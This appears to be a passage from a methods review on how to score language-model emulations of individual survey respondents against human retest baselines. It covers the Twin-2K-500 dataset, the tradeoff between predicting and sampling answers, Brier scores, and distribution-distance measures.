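The choice of baseline mattered a great deal for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building and testing emulations. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released it in *Database Report*. They recruited a US sample through the research platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and surveyed it in four waves. The first wave began on 29 January 2025 and drew 2,509 complete responses. The second and third followed at weekly intervals. On 25 February, the researchers invited the 2,154 people who had finished all three to a fourth wave, and 2,058 completed it. Those 2,058 people spent an average of almost two and a half hours on the surveys and earned $37 each.

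The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 14 were about demographics, 279 came from personality tests, 85 came from cognitive tests, and 34 measured economic preferences, such as patience and willingness to take risks. The remaining 88 came from a pricing study and 16 experiments on judgement and choice. In one experiment, participants judged a physician's decision to operate after learning how the operation had turned out. In the pricing study, they decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a random price.

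The fourth wave repeated these 88 questions and kept each participant in the same experimental condition, so that a changed answer couldn't come from a changed question. The interval varied because some questions had first appeared in January and others in mid-February. For the 49 questions that Ahn and colleagues later used to estimate reliability, the median interval was about four weeks. The retest covers only the 2,058 people who completed all four waves, about 82% of those who completed the first. They may be more careful than the people who dropped out, in which case typical respondents would be somewhat less consistent.

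Toubia and colleagues built each emulation by giving GPT-4.1-mini the person's answers to the other questions from the first three waves. They scored yes/no answers by exact match and other answers by distance accuracy, averaged the scores within each of 17 tasks, and gave every task equal weight. The emulations scored 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for the participants' own retest and 59.17% for random guessing. The paper reports the emulations' score as 88% of the retest score. Other models and ways of presenting the material scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

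The main comparison's only baseline was random guessing. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the scoring and added the item-mean baseline, which uses no information about the person. In their version, the retest scores 81.63%, the emulation 72.65% and the item-mean baseline 75.56%. The emulation reaches 89.0% of the retest score, while the item-mean baseline reaches 92.6%.

The original emulations close 56% of the gap between random guessing and the person's own retest four weeks later. If the baseline is instead the item mean, the average answer to each question, the reconstructed figure is −48%, because the emulation scores about three points below that baseline and the retest only six points above it. The narrow gap exaggerates the size of the negative number, but the sign is clear. It also left even a very good emulation little room to show any gain from information about the person.

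Although individuals changed their answers, the totals barely changed. When Toubia and colleagues plotted the share of participants willing to buy at each price, the curves from the third and fourth waves were practically indistinguishable. An emulation of the whole population would therefore have to meet a much stricter retest benchmark than an emulation of one of its members.

### Splitting answers into stable signal and noise

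Ahn and colleagues used two rounds of answers to the 49 questions with ordered scales to split each person's deviation from the average, on a 0–100 scale, into three parts. The person signal is the person's stable tendency to answer above or below others on questions in general. The person-by-item signal is the rest of the stable deviation, which is specific to one question. Noise is the part that changes between the two rounds.

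Suppose the average answer to a question is 50. Ana tends to answer 5 points higher than others on everything, and on this question she reliably goes another 20 points higher, so her stable answer is 75. If noise lowers her answer by 8 points in January and raises it by 4 in February, her recorded answers are 67 and 79.

One person's two answers aren't enough to separate these parts, but the researchers can estimate how much each contributes across 2,057 people. If deviations on different questions correlate across occasions, only the person signal can explain it under their model. If deviations on the same question correlate more strongly than that, the person-by-item signal explains the difference. The variation that doesn't carry over from one occasion to the other is noise.

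| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The stable parts add up to 61.2%, matching the retest correlation of 0.612, as the derivation requires. The correlation between a person's deviations on two different questions a month apart would average about 0.06, compared with 0.61 for the same question. Most of the noise affects single answers, while shifts in a person's general level between the two occasions, such as agreeing with everything one week, account for 1.3 percentage points of it.

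The person signal measures a tendency to choose high numbers, so its small size doesn't show that people lack a consistent character. One of the policy questions was about deporting more people who are in the country illegally. A conservative would tend to answer above the average there and below it on a policy that liberals favour, and the two deviations would largely cancel. Most of that conservatism would then appear as person-by-item signal. Even when the person-by-item signal is large, other information about Ana may therefore still predict it.

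GPT-4.1-mini nevertheless explained little of the variance that a perfect predictor could. On these 49 questions, its de-meaned R² was 5.28%, about 9% of the 61.2% maximum. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, or 0.29 after dividing by √0.612 to correct for noise in people's answers. In separate calculations, the model recovered about a third of the person signal and 10% of the person-by-item signal, compared with 88% and 58% for participants' own earlier answers.

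The 58% and the 37% in the earlier table have different denominators. An earlier answer explains 37% of all the variation in new deviations, including noise that nothing could predict, and 58% of the stable person-by-item part alone. The 58% is below 100% because the earlier answer is itself noisy. The shares in the table imply nearly the same figure, since 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) is 59%, where 37.5 is the noise in single answers. The 58% therefore mostly reflects how noisy the answers are, and a perfect emulation would score higher.

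It is less clear whether the shortfall comes from the model or from the material it was given. On the ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 points of a 55.7-point person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On the 29 questions from other tasks, it recovered 0.4 points out of 49.7. People had stable answers in both sets, so noise can't explain the difference. The personality tests and demographics may help a lot in predicting someone's politics but very little in predicting how they judge a gamble. The ridge regression reached 15.4%, a quarter of the ceiling, so the model is probably part of the problem, though the regression could also learn from other people's answers.

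If participants remembered some of their answers after four weeks, part of the 61.2% reflects memory rather than stable opinion, which would change these estimates. Ahn and colleagues conclude that most of what the model misses is stable signal. For noise to make up most of it instead, memory would have to account for almost 9 of the 61 points. That is possible, but participants would have had to remember a fair number of their answers to the 49 questions.

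Participants in the mega-study answered each question once, so it has no retest. Ahn and colleagues instead borrow the 61.2% reliability from Twin-2K-500 and estimate that GPT-4.1 recovers 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. The borrowed figure could easily be wrong for different questions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With a reliability of 50%, the estimate would be about 12%.

### Matching the benchmark to the score

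The retest figure depends on how agreement is measured, even for the same people over the same two weeks. In Park and colleagues' study, participants chose the same option both times on 58% of the 44 personality questions. Their scores on the five traits correlated at 0.88 across people between the two sessions, since each trait combines eight to ten questions and much of the noise cancels. Correlating the five trait scores within each person gives 0.95. A researcher who divides an emulation's score by one of these figures has to compute the emulation's score in the same way.

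A question can have high retest agreement but zero reliability. Suppose that everyone in a town answers yes to a question with probability 0.9, regardless of their earlier answer. Two answers from the same person then match 82% of the time (0.81 for two yeses plus 0.01 for two noes), but the correlation between them is zero because there are no stable differences between people. A correlation of zero would therefore be the best possible result for an emulation on this question, but it would look like complete failure if compared with the 82% retest agreement.

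The economic games show how much this matters. Park and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.90 for them in one place and 0.44 in another, because they calculate it in two ways, described in their appendix. For the 0.90, they correlate each person's five choices in the first round with the same person's five choices in the second, then average over people. As with the emulations, this correlation is high for anyone whose choices follow the usual pattern across games. For the 0.44, they take one game at a time, correlate first-round and second-round choices across people, then average over the games. This measures whether the people who were more generous in the first round were also more generous two weeks later. They were to some extent, with correlations from 0.31 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.50 for the amount sent in the trust game.

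| Measure | Interview-and-survey emulation | Retest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across games, within each person | 0.45 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Correlation across people, within each game | 0.11 | 0.44 | 25% |

Ratios that mix the rows are meaningless. Dividing 0.45 by 0.44 gives 102%, which would mean the emulation predicts people better than they predict themselves, and dividing 0.11 by 0.90 gives 12%. Of the two correctly matched ratios, the 25% concerns who gives more.

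Mean absolute error gives an even less favourable result for the emulation. On the 0–1 scale, participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, compared with errors of 0.28 for the sample average and 0.29 for the emulation. By this measure, people's own choices were consistent enough that a prediction could have improved somewhat on the sample average, but the emulation did not.

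## Whether an emulation should reproduce a person's inconsistency

An emulation that always answers A, the predictor, matches Ana 60% of the time. A second emulation, the sampler, draws a new answer each time from her true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It matches her only 46% of the time, the same rate at which Ana matches herself on a retest, because it varies its answers just as she does. Exact match therefore scores the sampler 14 points below the predictor, even though the sampler copies Ana's behaviour perfectly and the predictor never gives B or C, which together make up 40% of her answers.

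Other probabilities give the same result. Suppose a person picks option i with probability pᵢ and the emulation independently picks it with probability qᵢ. They agree with probability

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

This is an average of the person's probabilities, weighted by the emulation's, so it is highest when the emulation puts all its weight on the person's most likely answer. A sampler has q = p and scores the sum of the squared probabilities, which never exceeds the largest probability. The sampler and the predictor tie only if the person always gives the same answer or gives each of their answers equally often.

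Much the same is true of numerical answers. If a person's answer is a stable part plus noise, a predictor that outputs the stable part is off only by the noise. A sampler adds independent, equally large noise, which doubles the mean squared error and makes the typical error about 41% larger.

How much a perfect predictor can outscore the retest depends on how the inconsistency is spread across answers. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated 88.4% of their yes/no answers after two weeks. If every answer were equally unsteady, people would give their preferred answer 93.8% of the time (0.938² + 0.062² = 0.884), and a perfect predictor would score the same by always predicting that answer. In Converse's black-and-white model, where some answers are fixed and the rest are coin tosses, a perfect predictor would score only 88.4%, because nobody can predict a coin toss more than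 half the time. The real limit is probably somewhere in between.

If an emulation scores above the retest, and neither luck nor a change of mind between the two rounds explains it, the emulation has removed some of the person's variation by giving their likelier answers more often than they do. This happened on several factual questions in Park and colleagues' study. The interview emulation built with GPT-4o matched 97% of answers about whether the participant's mother had worked while they were growing up, which is 1.05 times the retest figure. That question has a fixed answer, so most of the inconsistency presumably came from memory errors or misclicks, and few people would want an emulation to copy those.

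An emulation that matches a person's original answers less often than the person does on a retest may be giving the same wrong answers every time rather than reproducing the person's variation. Researchers have to run the emulation twice to find out.

### How often emulations repeat themselves

Park and colleagues ran two of their Claude Opus 5.5 emulations a second time for 200 participants, independently and with identical settings. The table shows how often each emulation's two runs gave the same answer, and how often the participants repeated their own answers.

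| Task | Interview emulation | Interview-and-survey emulation | Participants, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Personality items | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 89% | 87% | 53% |

These emulations behave much more like the predictor than the sampler. They differ most from people on the personality items and in the games, where people are least consistent.

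The interview-and-survey emulation was consistent, but many of its answers were wrong. It matched 73% of these participants' survey answers and got 27% wrong, while its two runs differed on only 5% of answers. At least four fifths of its wrong answers must therefore have been the same in both runs.

By contrast, when GPT-4o's interview emulation answered all 177 survey questions again for 100 participants, it repeated 79% of its answers, while the participants repeated 81% of theirs. The emulation seems to have varied about as much as the participants did, but these figures don't show whether it varied on the same questions. For example, it could change its answer about a person's religion, which the person is sure of, and repeat its answer about foreign aid, which the person is unsure about.

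GPT-4o's inconsistency probably also made it look worse than it was. Claude Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more of the survey answers. But when Park and colleagues corrected the correlations for inconsistency in both the people and the emulations, they could not tell the two models apart on the survey. Much of the newer model's advantage may therefore come from answering more consistently rather than from capturing the person better. The comparison is confounded, though, because GPT-4o also had a longer prompt that made it reason step by step.

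How often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) set it to zero wherever the model allowed in *Fair Like Us?*, an audit of how language models judge fairness. At zero, a model gives its most probable answer every time, so even one that had learned Ana's probabilities perfectly would always say A.

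### Models that beat the judges they imitate

In the 1960s, psychologists studying expert judgement built simple emulations of experts and found that an emulation could be more accurate than the expert because it removed the expert's inconsistency. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores in the profile, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

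He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and their equations' predictions with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the equation's predictions correlated more strongly with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. The typical gain was small, from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for the equations. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% of the equations still predicted the diagnoses better than their psychologist did.

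An equation applies the psychologist's usual weighting of the evidence but never gets tired or bored. It also loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that one high score matters only when another is low. Goldberg's formula separates the two effects:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is how well a linear equation predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ is how well another predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained, and so measures the psychologist's valid nonlinear judgement. With the averages for the whole sample, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046. The difference is 0.026, close to the observed gain of 0.028. The equation therefore lost nearly two thirds of what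 it gained from consistency, because some of what looked like inconsistency was good judgement that a linear equation leaves out.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than the typical equation, with a correlation of 0.35. An equation fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports the idea that the gain comes from removing noise, since averaging had already removed most of it.

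Goldberg also describes an earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, in which a person learned a complicated rule that was deliberately nonlinear. The trained person's judgements correlated with the right answers at 0.84, while the predictions of a linear model of those judgements correlated with them at 0.89. Dudycha and Naylor concluded from such results in 1966 that the human should be "removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy".

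Such a model still reproduces the expert's mistakes. If experts share a misconception about what a test score means, their equations will contain it too, as Cronbach and Gleser warned in a passage that Goldberg quotes. A researcher who has the true outcomes can do better by fitting an equation to those. An equation fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, compared with 0.43 for the best of the 29 models. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a later review of this research, Dawes classes models of a judge as "improper" because their weights aren't chosen to best fit the outcome.

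These studies measured success against the diagnosis, but an emulation should be judged against the person. An equation that diagnoses patients better than the psychologist it models is a less exact copy of that psychologist. And when Ana says whether the government should cut services, there is nothing like a diagnosis to check her answer against.

### Error, or part of the person

Goldberg most clearly states the view that an emulation should leave noise out. If a clinician rates the same profile differently on two days without learning anything new about the patient, the difference can't contain any information. It is error that "can serve no other purpose than to attenuate his accuracy". The clinician would presumably agree. If Ana asks an assistant to screen job applicants the way she would, she doesn't want it to reject someone because it copied how she judges on a bad day. The same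 reasoning applies to alignment proposals that rely on one person's considered judgement.

Park and colleagues partly share this view. Their emulations answered personality items for the same trait more uniformly than people did. The researchers attributed this to less noise in the answers and did not count it as a distortion. But their criteria for comparing emulations with people also include repeating an answer when asked twice, and the benchmark for that is the 80% rate at which people repeat their own answers.

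The opposing view is that Ana's 0.3 probability of saying B is as much a fact about her as her preference for A, so an emulation that always says A makes her seem more decided than she is. Zaller and Feldman's theory supports this view. It implies that Ana says B when considerations she really holds come to mind, so an emulation that never says B would leave out one side of her ambivalence.

Some variation also has causes other than error. People respond to context, such as the order of the questions in the Cold War experiment about communist reporters. They also change, sometimes only for weeks, as the British respondents did. And they explore, so someone who thinks their usual dish is better may still order an unfamiliar one to find out. An assistant that always ordered the usual dish would match that person's choice on most evenings but would never find them a new favourite.

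These cases support random answers less than they first seem to. If Ana's answer depends on the previous question, a good predictor that knows that question should change its answer too. An emulation with recent enough information should also reflect a change of mind. So both sides can agree that an emulation should reproduce variation with a known cause. They disagree only about the remaining variation, which nobody can predict from the circumstances, and how much remains depends on what the emulation knows about those circumstances.

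Han and colleagues argue that training data and methods should preserve the distribution of people's views. They compared language models with 150 people who judged whether their share of a pirate treasure was acceptable. If three people out of four accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches 75% of the individual answers and always matches the majority, but it doesn't represent anyone who disagrees. When the researchers trained one model on the human judgements, it improved by settling on the most common answer. Their argument applies only partly to a single person. Always giving the majority answer in a population ignores people whose interests may differ, but an emulation that always answers A for Ana ignores only her own second thoughts, and she might prefer that.

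The predictor is therefore better for guessing Ana's next answer or making a decision on her behalf, while the sampler is better for studying how she behaves over many occasions. A shop can't learn how often she'll switch brands from an emulation whose answers never vary, and a negotiator who practises against one may be unprepared for her to change her mind.

An emulation used to plan an experiment also needs to reproduce the noise, because noisier answers require more participants. Suppose an emulation gets everything right except that it outputs only the stable part of each answer. With the reliability of 0.612 from Twin-2K-500, the standard deviation of its answers is √0.612, or 78%, of the human standard deviation. A treatment's effect on the average answer will then look 28% larger relative to the standard deviation. The required number of participants is inversely proportional to the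 square of this relative effect, so the researchers would recruit only 61% of the people they need.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

A researcher can avoid choosing between the sampler and the predictor by asking the emulation for its probabilities and scoring those. One way to score them is the Brier score, which is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the option the person chose, 0 for the others). A lower score is better.

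| Forecast (A, B, C) | Ana says A | Ana says B | Ana says C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ana's true probabilities now score best. "Always A", which had the highest exact match, scores worse than a forecast that gives all three options equal probability, because it assigns A a probability of 100% when Ana sometimes answers differently.

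The reason is visible when the expected loss is split into two parts:

expected loss = (1 − Σpᵢ²) + Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²

The first part depends only on the person. For Ana it is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, which is also how often she contradicts herself. The second part is the squared distance between the forecast and her true probabilities. It is 0.26 for "always A" and zero only when the forecast equals those probabilities, so an emulation gets the best expected score only by stating them. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Exact match is not strictly proper, because an emulation can raise its expected score by overstating the probability of the most likely answer.

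The method needs an emulation that states probabilities, or one that researchers can run often enough to estimate them. If researchers instead score each of the sampler's answers as a forecast made with certainty, the sampler, which is a perfect copy of Ana, has an expected loss of 2 × 0.54 = 1.08, the worst result so far.

Park and colleagues asked three of their emulations for the probability of every answer option, again for 200 participants. They report a skill score, which is the percentage by which an emulation's Brier loss is lower than that of a simple forecast. The simple forecast uses the share of the whole sample that gave each answer as that answer's probability. The demographic emulation's loss was 3% lower, the interview emulation's 21% lower, and the interview-and-survey emulation's 28% lower.

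All three emulations were well calibrated, which means that when one gave an answer a 70% chance, people chose it about 70% of the time. The demographic emulation had the smallest calibration error, although it had the least information about individuals. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that an emulation captures the individual. The emulations differed in how much their forecasts distinguished one participant from another.

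No emulation could reduce the loss by 100%, because participants' inconsistency would cause some loss even for a forecaster who knew everyone's true probabilities. If the participants' two answers were independent, that unavoidable loss is one minus their retest agreement, or about 0.2 per question. The simple forecast's loss must be between 0.41 and 0.65, because the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and random guessing was right 35% of the time. The largest possible reduction is then roughly 50% to 70%, and the best emulation achieved about half of that.

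Claude Opus 5.5's emulations gave the same survey answer in about 95% of repeat runs, so counting answers would suggest that the model was nearly certain of almost everything. When asked directly for probabilities, it gave much more realistic ones. A researcher who wants a sampler could therefore draw answers from these stated probabilities instead of running the emulation repeatedly.

The drawback is that a stated probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. An emulation might give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because Ana's answers vary in those proportions. It might give the same probabilities for a resident of the imaginary town where everyone always repeats their answer, because it lacks the information to tell which answer that resident gives. The expected Brier loss is 0.54 in both cases. Answers drawn from these probabilities would imitate Ana correctly but would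 make the resident seem as inconsistent as she is.

Researchers can distinguish the two by collecting a second round of answers. The emulation would forecast the pair of answers that a person gives on two occasions, and researchers would compute the Brier score over all nine possible pairs. The correct forecast gives a 46% chance that Ana's two answers match and a 100% chance that the town resident's do, even if the emulation has no information about which answer the resident will give.

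## Comparing the spread and shape of answers

When only the totals matter, as in polling, researchers compare the response distribution of a group of people with that of their emulations and ignore who gave which answer.

### Four measures for one question

Suppose the residents of a town rate a new tax from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and two emulations of the town rate it too.

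| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Narrow emulation | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Lopsided emulation | 0% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The ratio of standard deviations is the standard deviation of the emulation's answers divided by that of people's answers. The town's average is 3 and its variance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2. The narrow emulation has the same average but a variance of 0.4, so the ratio is √(0.4/1.2), or 0.58. A ratio below 1 means variance compression. An emulation can have a ratio of 1 and still get the average badly wrong.

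Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the narrow emulation it is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so a fifth of its answers would have to change to match the town's.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p is the town's share for an answer, q the emulation's share and m their average, then

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

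For the narrow emulation, the averages are 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The first sum is 0.071 and the second is 0.158, so the divergence is 0.115. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.34 here, so a reader comparing figures from two papers needs to know which measure each one used.

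Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, is the average number of scale steps answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Matching the town requires moving 10% of the narrow emulation's answers from 3 to 1 and another 10% from 3 to 5, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 steps.

| Measure | Narrow | Lopsided | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1 |
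| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.4 steps | 0.7 steps | 0 |

Which emulation scores better depends on the measure. Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence treat the answers as unordered categories, so moving someone from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving them from 1 to 5. Earth mover's distance takes into account the number of steps, which makes it better suited to rating scales but unsuitable for questions whose answers have no order, such as religion. The narrow emulation matches the town's average of 3, while the lopsided one raises it to 3.7, but a pollster who relied on the narrow one would conclude that nobody in town felt strongly about the tax.

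### The distance between two samples of people

Two groups of real people also differ in how their answers are distributed. If the pollster drew two random samples of n residents, the total variation distance between their answer distributions would average about Σ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(πn)), where pᵢ is the share of the town that gives answer i. For this town, that is 0.11 for samples of 100 people and 0.03 for samples of a thousand. This distance is the human benchmark for a population, as the retest is for a person. The narrow emulation's distance of 0.20 is about twice the benchmark for samples of 100 and six times that for samples of a thousand.

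As a researcher interviews more people, the benchmark based on the distance between two samples shrinks towards zero, but the one based on Ana's inconsistency stays the same.

Emulating more people removes chance variation but not the model's bias. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with eleven models and four tasks, which included predicting party preference and attitudes to immigration. The distance between samples of real respondents and the whole group fell towards zero as the samples grew. The emulations also came closer to the group at first, but they levelled off at around 50 to 100 emulated people, still some way from the human distribution.

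For their human reference, Park and colleagues instead had the same participants answer again two weeks later. On survey questions with ordered answers, the earth mover's distance between the two rounds was 0.03 steps, compared with 0.16 for the emulation built from interview and survey answers and 0.31 for the one built from demographics. Retesting the same people sets a stricter standard than drawing a second random sample, because the totals can move only if people change their answers. Two independent samples of 1,052 people from the imaginary town would differ by about 0.05 steps.

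### From silicon samples to narrow ones

*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, popularized comparing emulations with people by the distributions of their answers, and introduced the term "silicon samples". They gave GPT-3 the demographic backgrounds of respondents to ANES, the American election survey, and reported that the model reproduced the distribution of opinions within demographic subgroups. Their most demanding test used eleven of a person's survey answers to predict a twelfth. Ku, Liu and colleagues point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) that even this test compared patterns across the sample, and that Argyle and colleagues explicitly said they were not evaluating individuals.

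The original claim holds up fairly well on spread. For each item, Ahn and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the predictions Argyle and colleagues had released with that of the human answers. They did the same for the other three datasets they had rescored.

| Dataset | Median ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|
| ANES | 0.99 |
| Mega-study | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 | 0.49 |

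The ANES figure is based on only four questions. It may also partly reflect the model's age, since GPT-3 came before the training that turns language models into helpful assistants. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models without that training did better on questions that divide people, while models with it did better on questions where most people agree. The lowest ratio, 0.49, came from a model fine-tuned on human answers from other experiments, so training on human data doesn't reliably widen the spread.

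Answers can also have the wrong shape for reasons other than narrowness. In the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues measured the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the answers to each question. The skewness of the emulations' answers correlated at 0.40 with that of the human answers. The researchers then compressed the human answers to match the emulations' average and spread, and rounded them to the answer scale. The skewness of these compressed answers still correlated at 0.75 with that of the originals, so compression explains only part of the mismatch.

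How well an emulation fits also depends on how divided people are. Fröhling and colleagues tested six models on 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys. When they gave the models five attributes of each respondent, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ones on questions that divided people than on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Without those attributes, the predictions were closer on the questions where nearly everyone agreed. Their explanation is that models tend to give the majority's answer by default, so information about individuals helps where many people depart from the majority and mostly adds noise where few do.

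### Noodles and the pooled answer

A distance, like an accuracy score, means more when compared with the score of a simple predictor. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one of three brands. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would take. The researchers gave the models the respondents' profiles and the same promotions. For every promotion, the main baseline predicted the human answers pooled over all 12.

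For the number of packs, no model beat the pooled-answer baseline. The earth mover's distance from the human distribution averaged 0.64 packs for the baseline and 1.47 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher who looked only at averages would have picked a different model. Qwen3-VL-8B's error in average quantity was 0.73 packs, about half of Gemini's 1.43, but its distribution was further from the human one, at 1.81.

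No model beat the pooled answers on whether people would buy at all, either. People said yes about 95% of the time, and four of the models output yes every time. But five of the ten models beat the pooled answers on the choice of brand. The best had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled answers.

The difference probably arose because promotions moved people between brands but hardly changed whether they bought noodles, so a predictor that ignored the promotion lost little accuracy on the second question. The pooled answers also had an advantage because they included the answers they were used to predict. Overall, the models captured some of how a promotion changes the choice of brand but were poor at reproducing how much people differ in the quantity they buy.

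### How answers go together

An emulation can match the distribution of answers to each question perfectly and still get the relations between answers wrong. Suppose half of a town supports a new library, half supports a new car park, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then a quarter of residents want both, a quarter want neither, a quarter want only the library, and a quarter want only the car park. An emulation in which half the residents want both and half want neither has the right totals for each question, so it scores perfectly on all four measures above, but the correlation between the two answers is 1 instead of 0.

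When there are many questions, researchers often average the strength of the correlations over all pairs. They also use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component. If people's answers mostly followed from a single left–right dimension, this component would account for a large share of the variance. In the example of the library and the car park, it accounts for 50% of the variance in the town's answers and 100% in the emulation's.

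Park and colleagues used both kinds of measure across eight distortions known from earlier research. For each distortion, they measured the gap between the demographic emulation and people, then computed how much of that gap the emulation built from interview and survey answers had closed.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in question averages, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
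| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Earth mover's distance, in steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variance share of first principal component | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average strength of correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
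| Excess self-interest in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median of the last column is 53.5%. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews and answers, and it closed a median of 69%. The same model fine-tuned with demographics alone closed 28%. No emulation completely removed any of the distortions.

These percentages are measured from the demographic emulation, which did badly, so closing half the gap can still leave a large error. Experimental effects were still almost five times too large. Compression contributes to this because researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. But compression alone would have to shrink the standard deviation to a fifth of people's to inflate effects fivefold. Unless answers varied far less in the experiments than in the survey, the emulations must also have reacted too strongly to the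 treatments. This row is based on only five experiments, and its 95% interval runs from 27% to 73%.

The first-component row also repeats most of the information in the average-correlation row above it, so the median includes much the same improvement twice. If all 72 ordered questions were equally correlated, average correlations of 0.12, 0.21 and 0.36 would produce first components with 13%, 22% and 37% of the variance. The reported shares are 14%, 24% and 43%.

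The −4% for economic games depends on how Park and colleagues defined the distortion. They counted only departures from human behaviour that would earn the player more money. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 64% of the time, the demographic emulation 98% and the richer emulation 70%. The richer emulation's improvement didn't count because it corrected excess generosity. When the researchers counted errors in both directions, the richer emulation closed 42% of the gap, almost entirely because of this one game.

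Noise can make the correlation measures look better than they should. Of the five prompted emulations, the one built from people's short self-descriptions came closest to the human figure for average strength of correlation. But it was also the least accurate about individuals and had the narrowest spread of answers, with a ratio of 0.56. Park and colleagues attribute its weak correlations to noise, since random errors in two answers make them look less related. They also checked whether the pairs of questions that were strongly related in people were strongly related in the emulation. On this measure, the self-description emulation scored 0.80 and the interview-and-survey emulation 0.93.

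Correlations with group membership matter most to someone who wants to know how opinion differs between groups, such as liberals and conservatives. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group accounts for. Among Americans, political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in their demographic emulations the figure was as high as 67%. A pollster who trusted those emulations would report that the country was split over banks along political lines, although the share of people with a great deal of confidence in them only ranges from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the largest difference between groups was typically 2.3 times the real one on the American questions, and in half of the comparisons the wrong group came out as the most extreme.

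### Asking for probabilities

Much of the compression on single questions disappears when researchers ask models for a distribution instead of an answer. Chen and colleagues asked each model for the answer a respondent would give and, in a separate prompt, for the probability that the same respondent would choose each option. They then pooled the results from each prompt and compared them with the human distribution using Jensen–Shannon divergence.

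| Model | US survey, single answers | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answers | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

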